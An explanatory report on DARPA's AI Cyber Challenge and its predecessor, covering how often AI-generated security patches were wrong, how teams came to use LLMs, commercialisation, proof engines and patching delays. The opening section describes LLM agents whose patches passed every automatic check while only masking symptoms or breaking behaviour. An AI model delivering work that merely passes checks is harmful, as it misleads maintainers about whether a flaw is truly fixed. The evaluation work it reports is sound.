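A semantically incorrect patch passes the automatic checks but leaves the flaw in place or stops the program from doing something it should. Coverage of AIxCC often cites an error rate of 38% to 46%. Georgia Tech (2026) described this as the share of "AI-generated patches" that were semantically incorrect. That wording could suggest that the rate describes the finalists' entries.

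The figure comes from two LLM agents that the *SoK* researchers ran after the contest. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent taken from Atlantis and run by itself. The researchers gave both agents a working PoV and a crash report for each planted flaw. Two experts then examined the patches that had passed every automatic check and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) to be wrong.

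Some of these patches only hid the symptom. An agent might limit how many times an endless loop could repeat, for example, without correcting the cause. Other patches blocked one route to the flaw but left another open, or changed the program's behaviour. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another patch introduced a memory leak.

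The better finalists did well by comparison. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong, while Shellphish, which fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, had all 11 of its patches accepted. Those systems could choose which patches to submit, so the comparison somewhat overstates how well they did. Across all seven teams, only 99 of 202 patches were correct. Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain submitted 89 of the 103 that failed.

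The two reference agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an LLM from early 2025. *SoK* describes a jump in LLMs' ability to find and repair flaws by early 2026, so the 38% to 46% measures older technology. The weakness in the checks depends less on the model, since a test suite cannot catch a change in behaviour that none of its tests cover.

### How the finalists changed their minds

"As hackers we started this competition as AI skeptics," Kim told Georgia Tech (2025). He later explained that his team had tested the available LLMs at the start and found none usable. When the team replaced the meaningful names in code with nonsense words, the models could no longer follow it. Around the time of the semifinal, newer models could follow such code, even when the team had written it for the test and no model could have seen it in training. The team then built LLMs into much of its system.

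According to Team Atlanta's August 2024 post, the team expected from the start to rely heavily on LLMs, and within five months it had an LLM-based prototype that did well on its own benchmark. It turned back towards fuzzing when it learned that a PoV had to be an input that triggered the flaw, because LLMs could point to suspicious code much more easily than they could build such an input. The early reluctance to use LLMs therefore came from both the contest's rules and the weakness of the models.

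Theori's Tyler Nighswander, a CGC winner, called AIxCC "a massive shift in what I think is possible" on DARPA's podcast. He had expected the systems to solve planted problems and was surprised when they also found real flaws unknown to the projects' maintainers. He and Kim had spent two years on the contest and had reason to think well of it, but they also knew the older methods firsthand. Kim still considered those methods essential and described LLMs as slow and expensive to build into a larger system.

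### How far LLMs changed the problem

The scores of the two contests cannot settle the question because the tasks were too different. AIxCC's systems worked with source code and had to meet an easier standard of proof. They also had six days instead of nine hours, harnesses that led to the flaws, and the benefit of nearly a decade of improvements in fuzzing.

The evidence supports a substantial but partial change in how flaws are discovered. Fuzzing alone reached more than half of the planted flaws, and LLMs probably account for most of the 22 others that the finalists found. Many of those 22 came with a recent code change to examine, which fits the more modest possibility Adams raised in 2024, that AI would help with "well-constrained subproblems".

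Repair changed more, though nobody has measured by how much. CGC's systems protected programs mainly with general hardening and safety checks added to machine code. AIxCC asked for source code fixes that kept the program working as intended, and all seven finalists used LLMs to write them. *SoK* does not test a patching tool without LLMs on the same flaws, so repair has no figure equivalent to the 34 flaws that fuzzing found.

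## From contest entries to software in use

### Mayhem as a product

CGC paid for two years of research on what became a commercial product, Rebert told Vamosi. After the win, Brumley said the prize money would help bring Mayhem to consumers and protect personal data on devices such as smartphones, Carnegie Mellon University reported. The first customers, however, were military. A little over a year after the contest, the Pentagon's office for working with start-ups gave ForAllSecure a two-year, seven-figure contract to apply the technology to systems that included Navy ships and aircraft, according to CyberScoop. A five-year contract followed in April 2020, and its widely quoted value of $45 million was the most the Pentagon could spend. C4ISRNET (2020) named Air Force, Navy and Army units already working with the company.

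These customers got only part of the system that had competed in 2016. Simonite reported in *This bot hunts software bugs for the Pentagon* that Brumley had put aside Mayhem's ability to attack. Customers did not get automatic patching either. In ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense*, Brumley wrote that early users had taught the company to concentrate on finding flaws. He also thought the world was "not ready for fully autonomous patching", because lawyers had suggested that customers who let Mayhem alter another company's program might break its licence or lose their right to support.

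Mayhem found flaws in real products. Within minutes, it found a vulnerability in the control software of a passenger aircraft that also had a military version, and the manufacturer confirmed and fixed the flaw. David Haynes, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, gave Mayhem a program that resized images and a few sample photographs. Mayhem altered the photographs until one crashed the program, and Cloudflare made the tool a standard part of its security testing.

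Setup work and technical limits, rather than the cost of finding bugs, kept such tools from wider use. Brumley put the Debian run at 28 cents per new bug and $21 per working exploit. Haynes told Simonite that fuzzing was still uncommon in industry because most tools needed careful adaptation to each program. Mayhem needed less adaptation, but in 2020 it worked only on Linux programs. Ruoyu Wang, who had competed with Shellphish, said that automatic tools could not yet help much with complex internet services. In the summary of a talk on his years in the field, Brumley recalled that customers weren't asking for answers to hard scientific problems and "just want it to work".

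ForAllSecure launched its first commercial product in 2019 and later renamed itself Mayhem Security. Bugcrowd (2025), a company that organises outside hackers to test its clients' software, announced in November 2025 that it had bought the firm for an undisclosed sum. By then Mayhem also tested the interfaces through which programs exchange data, and supplied practice environments for training LLMs. Its customers included Deloitte, according to The Stack. CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing* reported that the company had raised at least $36 million but had only 11 employees, which suggests that it had remained a specialist supplier.

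### Making the AIxCC systems usable

Four of the seven AIxCC finalists' systems were public on the day of the results, and officials promised the other three within weeks, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. The organisers also set aside $1.4 million for teams that could show their technology at work in critical infrastructure.

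The systems were still not easy to run after they were published. In OpenSSF's *From Skeptics to Believers*, Kim said that Atlantis depended heavily on the contest's cloud set-up and on a computing budget that most people would never have. Samsung, whose engineers had helped build Atlantis, could start using the open version on its own projects immediately. Andrew Chin, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, said in the university's *From Competition to Community* (2026) that incompatible infrastructure and a lack of long-term maintenance were obstacles for others.

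Chin leads OSS-CRS, a framework that gives every cyber reasoning system the same interface. A developer adapts a system to the interface once, and it can then run on a laptop or in the cloud, against any project already set up for OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Users can cap the processor time and LLM spending of each system. Team Atlanta has moved Atlantis to the framework.

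OSS-CRS can also run several systems together and choose among their patches. Jeff Diecks of the Linux Foundation wrote in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that this approach consistently did at least as well as the best single system at producing correct patches. By April 2026 OpenSSF had accepted OSS-CRS as a project under its working group on AI and machine learning security. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain, built by the finalist All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, and has formed a special interest group on cyber reasoning systems.

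### Flaws in real projects

The contest left a list of suspected flaws in real software. OpenSSF brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), where Woeste works, to deal with them. OSTIF chose the security firm Ada Logics, which reproduced 27 issues. DARPA had counted 18 real flaws, and *SoK* gives 25. The affected projects included cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

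Not all 27 issues needed a security fix. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, tell users in its documentation to expect any type of exception, a kind of error that can stop a program, so they did not count such errors as vulnerabilities. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the other issues. Some projects fixed bugs before Ada Logics had finished checking them, probably because the AIxCC teams had already sent the projects their fuzzing harnesses, which found the same bugs again.

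The teams went on searching after the contest, and Woeste gives these totals:

| Team | Flaws found | Projects | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 26 | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | not given | not given | not given |

FuzzingBrain's finds include flaws in CUPS, the printing system on many Linux computers. Twelve of the flaws 42-b3yond-6ug found were in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and related components. Maintainers had confirmed about two-thirds of the flaws that each of the other two teams reported. Some of the unconfirmed reports may have been awaiting a reply from maintainers.

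These figures come from an organisation that helps the teams report flaws, and they don't show who wrote the fixes. In "several cases" from the contest, the report came with a machine-written patch, but Woeste does not say how many of those patches the maintainers accepted. The totals are therefore much better evidence that the systems can find flaws than that maintainers will use machine-written patches.

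### Purpose-built systems and general models

Kim and several teammates later joined Microsoft and built MDASH, which searches large codebases for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes. In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Kim said that AIxCC had influenced everything they had done there. MDASH has more than 100 AI agents that each look for a particular type of flaw. A general model finds more than half of the bugs, though these are relatively shallow, and the specialised agents catch flaws that it would miss.

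Other evidence from 2026 shows how much general-purpose models can do. Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026) discussed a demonstration by Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini in which Claude Opus 4.6 found and exploited vulnerabilities in popular open-source projects. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.

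General models have therefore taken over much of the work of finding flaws, and may well be better at it than the 2025 contest entries. But neither example compares a 2026 model with Atlantis on the same flaws, and a cyber range tests the ability to attack systems, not to repair them.

Purpose-built software still has a role around the model. An LLM has to read all the code in a large program to work out which functions call which others, which is expensive. Conventional analysis tools do this quickly and cheaply, and MDASH gives their results to its agents. It also combines duplicate reports and tries to build an input that triggers each flaw. Because MDASH does not depend on any one LLM, its makers can replace the models as better ones appear. Kim leads the laboratory behind MDASH and so has an interest in this view, but OSS-CRS follows a similar design and can combine contest systems with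 newer general coding agents.

### Lessons from the move into use

At the time of the final, Carney said he wanted the code published so that others could experiment with it and improve it. Brumley had already learned that publishing code creates more work. His talk summary contrasts the plan to "just open source it" with the discovery that maintaining software is hard. The trouble others had running the AIxCC systems supports this.

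Systems also have to be cheap to run. Carney told OpenSSF's podcast that he had expected technical success to be expensive, and was surprised that each flaw found or patch produced cost only tens to hundreds of dollars. Kim's experience was less encouraging, because a low average cost is little help to a volunteer who must first reproduce an expensive cloud set-up. The spending caps in OSS-CRS address that problem.

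Kim and OSTIF insisted on proving a flaw before reporting it. Kim said developers ignore security tools that raise too many false alarms. Because maintainers already receive many poor reports, OSTIF confirmed every contest finding before contacting them.

The Apache POI case showed that a working PoV does not establish that a project regards the behaviour as a flaw. Woeste concluded that systems should check their findings against a project's documentation before reporting them. MDASH has a similar check, in which one agent argues, as a defensive developer might, that the behaviour is intentional. Maintainers can settle such questions sooner if teams involve them early. One of the main subjects of OpenSSF's *Cyber Reasoning Systems* (2026) is how to introduce AI findings to maintainers responsibly.

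Diecks reported that OSS-CRS's own developers examined 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found that 20% to 40% were semantically incorrect. Choosing among several systems' patches reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, which supports having people review patches.

These lessons come from organisers, finalists and OpenSSF. In later public remarks, Adams also said proof is needed, but she has been interested in a stronger kind than a crash.

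### Adams on proof engines

In *AI Cats and Mice*, a keynote at the BSides Canberra security conference, Adams (2025) asked how AI was changing the way vulnerabilities enter software and the way people discover them. The published abstract does not include an answer. She returned to the subject on Security Conversations in May 2026. According to the episode notes, she and the two hosts discussed why "verifiers and proof engines are the key to effective AI" and the case for building security checks into code-writing tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The notes do not quote Adams or explain her reasoning.

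A proof engine is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules. To use one on software, someone first states exactly what the software must do, in a specification. Take a function that copies n characters into a stretch of memory with 64 places, numbered 0 to 63:

```
for i from 0 to n - 1:
    memory[i] = text[i]
```

The specification might require every i to lie between 0 and 63. The function does not limit n, so the requirement does not follow, and the engine will reject any attempted proof. If the function first rejects any n above 64, then i ≤ n − 1 ≤ 63, and the engine can accept a proof. That proof covers every possible text, whereas a fuzzer tests only the texts it tries.

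Experts used to write such proofs by hand, which kept the method rare. LLMs can now write them, and nobody has to trust the LLM, because the engine rejects any faulty step. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that a Microsoft team used LLMs to verify about 50 standard algorithms and data structures in weeks, with more than 100,000 lines of checked proof. Kathleen Fisher, who had directed the DARPA office behind AIxCC, discussed combining LLMs with machine-checked proofs in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, including the use of this combination in training coding models.

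The halting problem means no method can decide every case, but it does not rule this out, because an engine only has to check the proof it is given. The specification is a more practical weakness. A proof that the function stays within its memory does not show that it copies the right text, so a patch that broke some behaviour could still pass if the specification left that behaviour out. Kim also told Microsoft that LLMs are poor at finding flaws that depend on a formal specification, because they have to reason about its strict wording and ordinary code together.

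Another part of the May episode has the heading "Why this is bigger for defense than for offense". The notes give no reasons, but Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* argues that finding a flaw is worth more to defenders because they can patch it and deny it to attackers forever. Proof engines add to that advantage, since ruling out a whole class of flaws helps only defenders.

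The advantage depends on the defender acting in time. The notes also include the idea that "every LLM bug is a public bug", presumably because anyone with a similar model could find the same flaw.

### Whether patching is the real bottleneck

Rob Joyce, a former head of the National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Directorate, made the main objection to this optimism in September 2025. He said some people expected LLMs to find and patch bugs before attackers could use them, but "we suck at patching". Large technology companies might keep up, but much other software is old or unsupported, or has nobody available to install a patch, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Joyce thought AI already found flaws faster than people. He cited XBOW, an AI agent that had reached the top of the leaderboard at HackerOne, a service through which hackers report flaws to companies.

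Installing patches can take especially long in health care. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department, said at the AIxCC final that patching a vulnerability in that sector can take an average of 491 days, compared with 60 to 90 in most other industries. He blamed old, specialised devices and the need to keep hospitals running at all hours. The finalists took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch, but writing patches faster doesn't solve either problem.

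An exploit researcher known as Chompie said in The CyberWire's *AI Security Brief 6.18.26* (2026) that AI-assisted discovery was "outpacing the ability for vendors to patch". Chompie also expected trouble from "patch-gapping", in which attackers exploit a flaw after a fix is released but before it is installed. A published fix can show attackers where to look, so producing fixes faster could increase the danger for organisations that are slow to install them.

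AIxCC's organisers had anticipated part of the objection. Carney said on DARPA's podcast that "patching is where we really change the game", and the contest's scoring favoured patches over PoVs. Automatic patching helps where maintainers are willing but short of time. Of FuzzingBrain's 43 confirmed flaws, 36 already had patches, which suggests that maintainers usually fix a flaw once they confirm it. A correct patch supplied with the report would save them work. But those 36 fixes were in the projects' own code, and the count does not show how many users had installed them.

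Automatic patching could in principle fix some of the abandoned software that worried Joyce. CGC's systems repaired binaries without the source code or the original programmers, and Kim's team at Microsoft wants to extend MDASH to programs without source code. The legal doubts Brumley encountered in 2020 would apply to many such repairs, and someone would still have to test and install the altered program. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, asked for help with that kind of work in an open letter in August 2026. In *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*, Otto (2026) reported that the companies sought funding and hands-on support for critical infrastructure organisations with small budgets.

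Security checks inside code-writing tools would avoid the delay for the flaws they caught, because a flaw removed before release needs no later patch. Carney had hoped the AIxCC systems would be used this way, and Microsoft's developers already run MDASH on code before releasing it. Fixes for the hospital devices and unsupported programs already in service still have to reach each machine.
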